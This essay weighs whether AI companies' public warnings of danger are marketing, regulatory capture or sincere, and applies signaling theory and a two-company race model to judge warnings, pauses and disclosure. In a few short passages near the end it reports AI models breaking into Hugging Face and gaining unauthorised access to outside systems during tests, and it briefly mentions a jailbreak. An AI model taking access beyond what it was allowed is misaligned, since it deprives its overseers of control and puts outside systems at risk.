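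Some of the companies' behaviour fits Serazio's theory. OpenAI, for example, promoted Astra partly on its perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures skill at attack. But Anthropic's prospectus, the document written for people who may buy its shares, fits the theory badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Lawyers heavily shape these documents, so this isn't conclusive evidence against the theory. Randall (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, that OpenAI's Sam Altman was issuing similar warnings in September while calling a stock market listing of his own company "ill-advised".

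Some of Anthropic's investors seem to doubt that warning of doom is good for business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk about doom less, though another investor found the warnings credible. The Information describes a meeting where a director proposed a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei rejected the idea, saying that "the stakes here are more existential".

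Defenders of the companies also point out that few industries advertise that their products may kill people. Airlines don't, because their own customers would be among the dead, but arms manufacturers advertise destructive power because their customers expect to use it on others. A model that finds software flaws is closer to a weapon in this respect, since a bank can buy it and use it before attackers do. If a model escapes its makers' control, the customer may be among the victims, as with a faulty aircraft. The sales theory is therefore much more convincing for the Mythos warning than for warnings about losing control of AI. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about an operational or security failure that costs a company money.

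### Scarcity

Restricting a product can make people want it more. Companies that get early access can feel important, and those left out may wonder what their competitors have. Marcus's account of Mythos relies on a similar effect. He says Anthropic kept the model from the public, let excitement build, then sold it to anyone "for the right price".

If this account is right, restrictions should be short and end in a wide release. The wait was nine months for GPT-2, two months for Fable 5 (the public model of Mythos's class), and less than four weeks for Astra. But a cautious developer would produce much the same timeline, since it would hold a model back while building safeguards and release it when the safeguards were ready.

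The changes made during the delay are more informative. Fable 5's filters kept the public from getting the full hacking ability that Anthropic had publicised in April. A company interested only in building demand would have sold customers that full ability. But the free use that Anthropic offered through Glasswing let some of the world's largest potential customers try the product as well as fix their software.

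GPT-2 is an awkward precedent for Marcus because OpenAI gave the model away, so the restriction cannot have increased sales of it, although it may have drawn attention to the company. A developer could also describe a model as too dangerous when it is really unfinished or too expensive to run for the public. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference, because they would need the company's internal plans, and probably its order book, to know what the delay cost or earned.

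### A reputation for safety

A company may also win customers by seeming more careful than its rivals. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour with their warnings (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that people want to know AI is being developed safely.

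The best evidence that principles can attract customers comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused to give way, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead. The State Department and the Treasury also said they would stop using Anthropic. In the following days, Anthropic's app became the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores, and the company reported record sign-ups, according to Fortune (2026).

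However, the customers were responding to a refusal, not to a warning that Claude was dangerous. The several days of news about the company that they had just seen might also have increased downloads by itself. And many people who download a free app never pay for anything, while a government department is a large customer.

Paid advertisements for AI rarely mention danger. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. One exception was a television commercial that Anthropic ran during the 2026 football World Cup. It opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, and stressed the need to ask "hard questions" about AI. Anthropic's marketers evidently thought that some viewers would like a company that raised the subject of danger.

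The warnings may lead others to dislike AI. By August, Amodei was answering criticism that his talk of mass job losses and concentrated power had fed a public backlash against AI. He conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and said the best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer". If the warnings fed the backlash, they may have improved Anthropic's standing among AI companies while making the whole industry less popular.

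An experiment could test quite cheaply whether a warning attracts or repels customers. Researchers would show people the same product announcement with or without the warning, then ask how capable the model seemed, how far they trusted the company and what they would pay. No such study of an AI company's warning appears to exist, so claims either way still rest on anecdotes.

### Fear and rules that burden rivals

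Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or a company within it, gets the rules to serve its own interests. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

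The mechanism is plausible because some costs of regulation barely depend on a company's size. If every new model needed an independent evaluation costing $5 million, each evaluation would cost less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already made a similar accusation against Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily denied wanting to control the industry and objected to the label "doomer".

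Sacks can point out that the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for regulation and for independent tests before release. The experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the executives were trying to set the terms. Amodei has endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and established firms could have considerable influence over such a body. Anthropic says it has been asking for regulation for years, which makes it less likely that the request is a tactic adopted just before the listing, though it could still be a long-term one. A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports exemptions for small developers, because rules that applied only to the largest developers would spare the start-ups Sacks wants to protect and mostly burden Anthropic and its main competitors.

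Talk of extinction is also an odd way to make voters demand regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effect on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work.

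So far the warnings have brought Anthropic trouble in Washington rather than favourable rules. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and Sacks has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company still expects to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

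A prospectus lists many things that may never happen, and some of the disputes it describes have other causes. The Pentagon dispute was about military use, and the government's suspension of Fable 5 followed an alleged jailbreak. Even so, a company that wanted only to win over regulators would probably have changed its approach by now. Sacks could reply that a failed attempt at regulatory capture is still an attempt, or that Anthropic is counting on a friendlier government later.

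### Distraction from present harms

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat fears of AI takeover as symptoms of corporate hype, and reject the idea that such warnings are the opposite of AI boosterism. According to Scroll.in's summary, they argue that people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction share an almost religious faith in the technology, and that this faith lets companies keep control of how AI develops while the public overlooks stereotyping, bad working conditions and environmental damage. They also accuse people who fear extinction of inconsistency. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that anyone concerned about humanity's future ought to be building support for decarbonisation, but that the industry is instead racing to build larger models that use more energy.

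Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026. She said Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had taken the same side and called for "serious discussion about actual risks".

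Researchers have directly tested only this marketing mechanism. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

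The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
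|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 did, by 0.42 points among participants who had read the existential headlines. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3 was the better test because it had more participants, and each rated every statement rather than one chosen at random. Its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

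*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that people should generally disbelieve claims that one worry about AI crowds out another. The experiments don't fully support that rule, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what ordinary people thought just after reading a few headlines. Shoker, like Bender and Hanna, is at least as concerned with what legislators, journalists and funders do with their limited time and money. A committee that uses its one hearing to discuss extinction cannot use it to discuss surveillance, even if every member cares about both. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale, but the experiments were not designed to detect it.

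Amodei's own warnings also count against the distraction theory. He has talked at length about job losses and concentrated power, and a company trying to distract the public from such problems would not have its chief executive predict them.

The first row of the table also bears on Serazio's theory. Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring whether people infer power from danger. But the headlines concerned AI in general, and people can think a technology more capable of causing catastrophe without thinking it any better at everyday tasks.

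### False, insincere or profitable

A warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. Outside reviewers have confirmed that Claude models found thousands of real software flaws, and announcing those flaws was also excellent publicity for Anthropic. Anthropic's critics have financial interests too, since Sacks invests in start-ups and AISLE sells a rival to Anthropic's approach, but people still have to examine their arguments.

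A false warning can also be sincere. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true, but no later evidence suggests that its staff thought the model was harmless.

Sincerity does not make a warning true, either. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Two months later, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) states that the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Such private fears are fairly good evidence against the charge of insincerity, because arguing with managers does little to attract customers. They are much weaker evidence about the models, since colleagues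 who work together and read the same things can all make the same mistake. Jones fairly objects that Coxon gave no evidence for his prediction, but that has no bearing on whether Coxon believes it.

A warning can be insincere and still be true. An executive might privately consider a new model harmless but call it dangerous to raise its price. If independent testers then find that the model can take over a company's network, the executive has still lied, but the public needs the warning. Exposing the lie without checking the danger would leave the network undefended.

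A company can profit from its warnings without planning to. People who fear AI may choose to work for a company that talks about the danger, journalists may give that company more coverage, and investors may notice the coverage. The company would then grow partly because of its warnings, even if everyone who wrote them was sincere. To show that the company was cynical, a critic would need evidence beyond this growth, such as internal messages in which executives dismiss a danger they describe in public, or security at the company's offices that is too lax for people who believed the warnings.

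## When a warning counts as evidence

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal messages, so they judge its warnings by what it says and does in public. Economists have studied the same problem with job applicants and salespeople, who know more than the people they are trying to persuade. This research helps explain why a warning alone is weak evidence of danger and why some other actions are stronger evidence, but it rests on assumptions that often don't hold for AI companies.

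### How far a warning should change a reader's mind

A warning is evidence of danger only if the company would have been less likely to issue it about a harmless model. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader initially thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The company warns about 90% of its dangerous models, but also about 60% of its harmless ones, because warnings attract attention. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and the company warns about 18 of them. It also warns about 48 of the 80 harmless ones. About 27% of the warnings (18 of 66) are correct, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

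Now suppose the company pauses work, at great expense, on 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. With 20 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, that makes 12 justified pauses and 4 unjustified ones. A pause should therefore raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to 75%.

The table also shows what happens when one of the pause rates changes, and when the company issues no warning.

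| What the company does | Rate if dangerous | Rate if harmless | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Pauses | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Pauses, with a higher rate for dangerous models | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Pauses, with a higher rate for harmless models | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Does not warn | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for the warning and 12 for the original pause. The difference comes mostly from the rate for harmless models. If the company also pauses whenever it runs short of computing power, its pause rate for harmless models might rise from 5% to 30%, making a pause only slightly better evidence than a warning. When a company warns this freely, the absence of a warning is more informative than a warning.

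These rates are invented, and no AI company has a long enough record to measure the real ones. Readers will also disagree about the starting figure of 20%. But Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that evidence with a higher likelihood ratio leads to a higher estimate whatever the reader believed beforehand, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a pause is better evidence than a warning.

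A company's pause and the warning that comes with it should not both count as evidence at full strength. A company that pauses will almost always explain why, so the warning adds very little.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such a statement can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant called Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the employer has one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

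Most speakers are somewhere in between: they want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such a speaker can be believed only by being vague, reporting a range that contains the truth. The message becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and its developer always wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. Exact figures would be useless, because the public would subtract 10 and the developer would then add 20. But the developer can credibly say either "below 30" or "above 30", and the public will assume the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the true figure is 30, the developer wants the public to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers the lower message when the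 true figure is below 30 and the higher message when it is above 30, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public could not believe any message.

The reassuring message in this example is also more precise, since it covers 30 points rather than 70. If a company is known to exaggerate danger, the public learns more from its reassurances than from its warnings.

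Public statements by AI companies are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and fully verifiable claims at the other. If investors can sue a company for false statements, its statements fall between the two, although a prediction or an opinion is hard to prove false.

AI companies also address several audiences at once. If customers see danger as a sign of power and regulators see it as a reason to intervene, a company is tempted to exaggerate the danger to customers and play it down to regulators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that opposite temptations can make a public statement credible even when neither audience could believe a private one.

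Suppose a company's warning about a dangerous model brings in $300 million of sales, because customers want the capability, and costs $200 million in extra regulation. The company gains by warning. A warning about a harmless model costs the same but brings in only $100 million before customers discover that the model can't do much, so the company does better by staying quiet. The public can then believe its warnings. If a false warning brought in $250 million, the company would warn in both cases, and the public couldn't tell from a warning whether the model was dangerous.

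The result changes when a speaker can prove its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that the speaker may then reveal everything in private but not in public. A company that briefs officials fully and tells the public little may therefore have good evidence.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe what it conveys. Spence (1973) illustrated the idea with education in *Job Market Signaling*. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

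A less productive worker who studied would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, less than the wage of 1 they could take without it. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so only the more productive workers study. Education identifies them even if it has taught them nothing useful.

Pausing a release can be evidence of danger because, on balance, it costs a company with a harmless model more than a company with a dangerous one. We would learn nothing from an expensive act that was equally worthwhile for every company. Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million in lost sales and earns it publicity worth $200 million. A company with a harmless model would lose $300 million by pausing, but a company that expected to pay for $600 million of damage if it released its model would be $300 million better off. If the publicity were worth $550 million, however, even a company with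 a harmless model would profit from pausing.

In Spence's signaling model, employers hire many people and later learn how productive they are, so they can correct a mistaken belief about education. But the public has seen very few pauses in AI development and can't check how many of those involved harmless models. Spence also assumed that each applicant appears too rarely to build a reputation. Unlike those applicants, the leading AI companies issue warnings repeatedly, which gives them a reason to be accurate, provided that somebody checks the old warnings.

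### When silence is informative

When a claim is easy to check, a company's silence can reveal more than its statements. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and is not allowed to lie, but can leave a box unlabelled.

A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Because buyers assume the worst the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman choosing which facts to tell a customer.

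Applied to AI, the argument counts against a company that withholds its safety test results, since it would have published good ones. It also counts against a company that announces an alarming ability without evidence, if evidence would have attracted customers.

The argument has several conditions that AI companies often don't meet. The most important exception is an information hazard. Unlike a seller hiding the number of apples, a developer that has found unpatched flaws in a browser has an honest reason to withhold details, so silence about how an attack works is weak evidence of anything. Silence about how many attempts the attack took, or whether outsiders reproduced it, is more suspicious because those facts would help attackers much less.

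The company must also know whether its model is dangerous, and the public must know that it knows. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and developers test 60% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones but publish only reassuring results. They publish results for 48 harmless models and nothing for the other 52, of which 20 are dangerous. A model with no published result therefore has a 38% chance of being dangerous. If developers had tested every model, all those without published results would be dangerous. A company can therefore make its silence look less suspicious by testing less.

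A company can disclose a great deal and still mislead its readers. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can report just the most favourable ones. Few readers will finish a system card as long as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, so it matters a lot which results the company puts in its summary.

In practice, the public has not consistently assumed the worst when a company stays silent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which OpenAI justified by saying the model was not "frontier", and that Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's system card weeks after releasing the model. Both companies drew criticism. But Fortune also suggested that Anthropic's openness about worrying behaviour by Claude Opus 4 might lead other companies to disclose less, to avoid a similar backlash. In Grossman's market, the company that disclosed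 more would have had the advantage.

Larger penalties for silence may not produce more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who must pay damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught rose. This result may not carry over to AI, because a public at risk differs from a buyer of an asset.

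### Ranking the signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company ties its hands by making a public promise that will be expensive or embarrassing to break. It pays sunk costs at the start, for example by building a testing facility, and instalment costs later, for example by continuing to check a system. It also pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them over time, as when research into more interpretable models eventually improves its products.

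The table ranks acts by how hard they would be for a company with a harmless model to fake, from hardest to easiest. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often companies would fake each one.

| Act | Kind of cost | Why it is hard to fake | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving hostile testers access | Tying hands | They would report that the model is harmless | The company may choose the testers or restrict what they publish |
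| Publishing hashes and later opening the files | Tying hands | The files would contain no real findings | The company may open only the files that suit it |
| Delaying a finished product | Instalment | The company loses sales for as long as it waits | The delay may have another cause |
| Making a dated prediction | Tying hands | The prediction would probably fail in public | Vague wording may make failure hard to establish |
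| Promising to stop or restrict a model | Tying hands | The company would have to keep the promise or visibly break it | The company may rewrite the promise |
| Spending money on defences | Sunk or reducible | The money would be wasted if there were no danger | The spending may also attract customers |
| Issuing a warning | None | It isn't | The company may warn whatever it has found |

Hostile testers come first because a company can decide whether to warn or pause, but not what an independent tester finds. Testers can also examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish, so the company loses its best excuse for silence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case for giving outside auditors deep, secure access to confidential information. It argues that public transparency alone can't solve the problem, because many details should stay private and take expertise to interpret. Giving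 testers access is much weaker evidence if the company can dismiss them or veto their report.

A company can publish a hash of a file to prove later what it knew earlier, as Anthropic has begun to do with the flaws its models find. But a company using this method for predictions could publish hashes of ten incompatible forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Readers need to know how many files the company hashed and what happened to each one. Anthropic's public ledger, which also lists withdrawn findings, provides some of this information.

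Delay is harder to interpret. Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions* and a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause over Astra a positive sign, according to Axios. She argued that a developer should be judged on whether it takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than on how long it waits. That is a sensible test of safety, but outsiders can measure a two-week pause much more easily than they can tell whether two weeks was enough.

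A dated prediction is useful only if people can agree whether it came true. Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would soon have Mythos-class models had a deadline, but people could disagree about what "many" and "Mythos-class" mean. The forecast would have been a stronger signal if Anthropic had named a benchmark, a score and a number of companies.

### Promises and their price

A promise constrains a company only if the company can break it and would suffer for doing so. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues, as its title suggests, that OpenAI's framework leaves the company free not to mitigate the risks it describes. A company risks little by making a promise that loose, even if it intends to follow through.

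Anthropic made a more specific promise in 2023. It divided its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its updated policy did not publicly define ASL-4, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy because the promise named a condition they could check. The most obvious penalty was criticism, which is a weak deterrent for a company with a valuable product to release.

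Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They explain that promises about such AI are especially hard to believe because a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain by breaking its word later. The country may also get new leaders, or its current leaders may want different things once they have more power.

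Both problems affect companies too. Anthropic has grown so fast that a $500 million penalty would now take about 4% of a quarter's revenue, when it would once have taken over half. The people who made a promise may also leave, as OpenAI's head of safety systems did in 2026. A fine that grows with revenue and a regulator that stays in place would address these problems better than good intentions would.

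Money already spent does even less to restrain a company, because the company can't recover it by keeping its word. Patell and Guest doubt that such spending can distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one when future gains are large enough, since the aggressive one would pay too. The free use Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing has a further weakness as a signal, because serving the models may cost Anthropic less than it would have charged.

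### Hidden costs and mistaken beliefs

A cost works as a signal only if other people can see it. *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with delaying its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and classifies the lost opportunity as an instalment cost. But the public learned of the delay only afterwards, and outsiders still can't tell how many customers Anthropic gave up or how ready the product was. Anthropic's restraint may have been expensive, but the company can't prove it.

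A company's other actions can also obscure a signal. In the same report, CSET discusses the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published in 2023, detailing the model's risks. Researchers valued the card, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had responded by trying to speed up their safety reviews. Anyone using the card to judge OpenAI's intentions had to weigh it against that launch.

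A sacrifice such as a pause can show at most that the company believes its own warning. Suppose a pause leaves a reader 95% sure that a company considers its model dangerous, that such beliefs are correct 70% of the time, and that 10% of the models companies consider harmless are dangerous. The reader should then put the chance of danger at 67%. Complete certainty about the company's sincerity would raise this only to 70%, so a longer or more expensive pause would help much less than better evidence about the model.

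A company's past warnings are one guide to how often its beliefs are correct. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jack Clark's policy team at OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2, and Dario Amodei led the research team that built it. Anyone who thinks they misjudged that model has some reason to trust their judgement less now that they are at Anthropic, though one uncertain forecast from 2019 is a short record. Their judgement also matters less for the parts of the Mythos warning that outsiders have since tested.

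## Warning of catastrophe while continuing to build

An AI company could prove that it believed its own warnings of catastrophe by giving up the technology, because a company that was only pretending would not make that sacrifice. None of the leading developers has done this. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic declined to, but Axios pointed out that neither was stopping.

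### The objection

If the owners of a chemical plant said their plant had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the city, residents would expect them to close it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic kept training models, and its shares began trading two months later.

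The comparison favors the company. The plant endangers one city, while Hubinger was talking about a risk to everyone, including billions of people who never agreed to it and will not share the profits. The plant's owners also aren't making it more dangerous every year. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

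Critics argue that a company that warns of catastrophe while continuing to build is either dishonest about its fears or gambling with other people's lives, and that in the second case the public has little reason to trust its judgement about safeguards. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on similar grounds in 2025, writing that someone with Amodei's fears who keeps building must be either dishonest or convinced that nobody else deserves to have the technology.

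Continuing to build AI while warning of catastrophe is strong evidence of insincerity only if people who truly feared AI would seldom find a reason to build it. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to believe its warnings or to be pretending, and that 99% of pretenders would keep building. If only 30% of believers would, learning that the company keeps building should lower the reader's estimate of its sincerity from 50% to 23%. If 90% of believers would, the estimate should fall only to 48%.

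### The developers' defences

The most common defence is that others would build the technology anyway. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it more bluntly, saying "We can't pause" because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

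This defence is weaker for a company at the front of the race. Somebody else might well build an equally capable model eventually, but the leader affects how soon that happens. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. By the same reasoning, a company that brings those models forward by a year increases the danger.

Amodei's second defence is that a careful company at the frontier can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Anthropic (2026) also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing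 its own in 2023. Amodei acknowledges that a company has most influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field.

A frontier company can also study the most capable models. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. But a company that already has such a model can study it without training a stronger one.

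The third defence is that stopping alone achieves little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that one company could pause immediately, but argues that this would only change which company was in front. No leading developer has tried pausing alone. If a company worth nearly a trillion dollars stopped and published its reasons, legislators might take more notice than they do of essays. But they might also do nothing, in which case the company would have given up its influence for very little.

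Amodei also appeals to the people AI could save. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay could mean more such deaths, but caution is still justified if the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.75 percentage points.

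### A case with two companies

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important in AI, so a two-company example is a reasonable simplification. Suppose Careful and Hasty are racing to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. Careful's managers put the risk at 5% if Careful wins and 20% if Hasty does. Each has an even chance of winning, so the overall risk is 12.5%.

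If Careful stops, Hasty is certain to finish first. But with no rival close behind, Hasty can spend longer on safety, and Careful's managers think this would lower Hasty's risk from 20% to 15%. They should keep building, since the risk if they do is 12.5%, which is less than 15%.

The table shows how easily that answer changes.

| What Careful's managers assume | Risk if Careful builds | Risk if Careful stops alone | Safer choice |
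|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimates | 12.5% | 15% | Build |
| Hasty's risk falls to 10% when it has no rival | 12.5% | 10% | Stop |
| Careful's own risk is 12% rather than 5% | 16% | 15% | Stop |
| Hasty's risk is 10% with no rival, and Careful's good example cuts it to 14% during the race | 9.5% | 10% | Build |

Outsiders cannot check any of these estimates, and the companies barely can either. No AI has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no record to calculate a rate from. An outside evaluator could check whether Careful follows its safety procedures, but not whether following them makes the risk 5% or 12%. Past incidents don't settle which real company is safer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was the more serious case, but Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

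Hasty's managers probably think their company is the careful one. Suppose the two companies are in fact equally dangerous, with a risk of 15% if both build and 10% if only one does. Each believes the original estimates, with itself as Careful, and keeps building because it thinks this reduces the risk from 15% to 12.5%. In reality, either company could reduce the risk from 15% to 10% by stopping.

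Both would do better still if they paused together until safety research caught up. If the pause reduced the risk to 3%, it would be better than every other outcome in the table, whichever estimates were right.

### Calls for a halt, and doubts about the danger

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody, however careful, could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If the risk of catastrophe is 95% whichever company wins the race, a careful company doesn't reduce that risk by competing. Nor can it justify building the AI on the grounds that somebody else would, even if that is true. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide halt and enforce it. A company that shared their estimate of the risk would have no good reason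 to keep building and a strong reason to lobby for the halt.

Researchers who drafted a treaty along these lines accept that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right about the difficulty, but governments have not seriously tried to negotiate a halt, so there is little evidence that they would fail.

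LeCun and Yudkowsky and Soares agree on almost nothing except that the companies' words don't match their conduct. LeCun has long argued that human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, both of which language models lack, and he regards fears of extinction as baseless. If he is right, every risk in the two-company case is close to zero, so the companies can build in good conscience but should stop frightening people.

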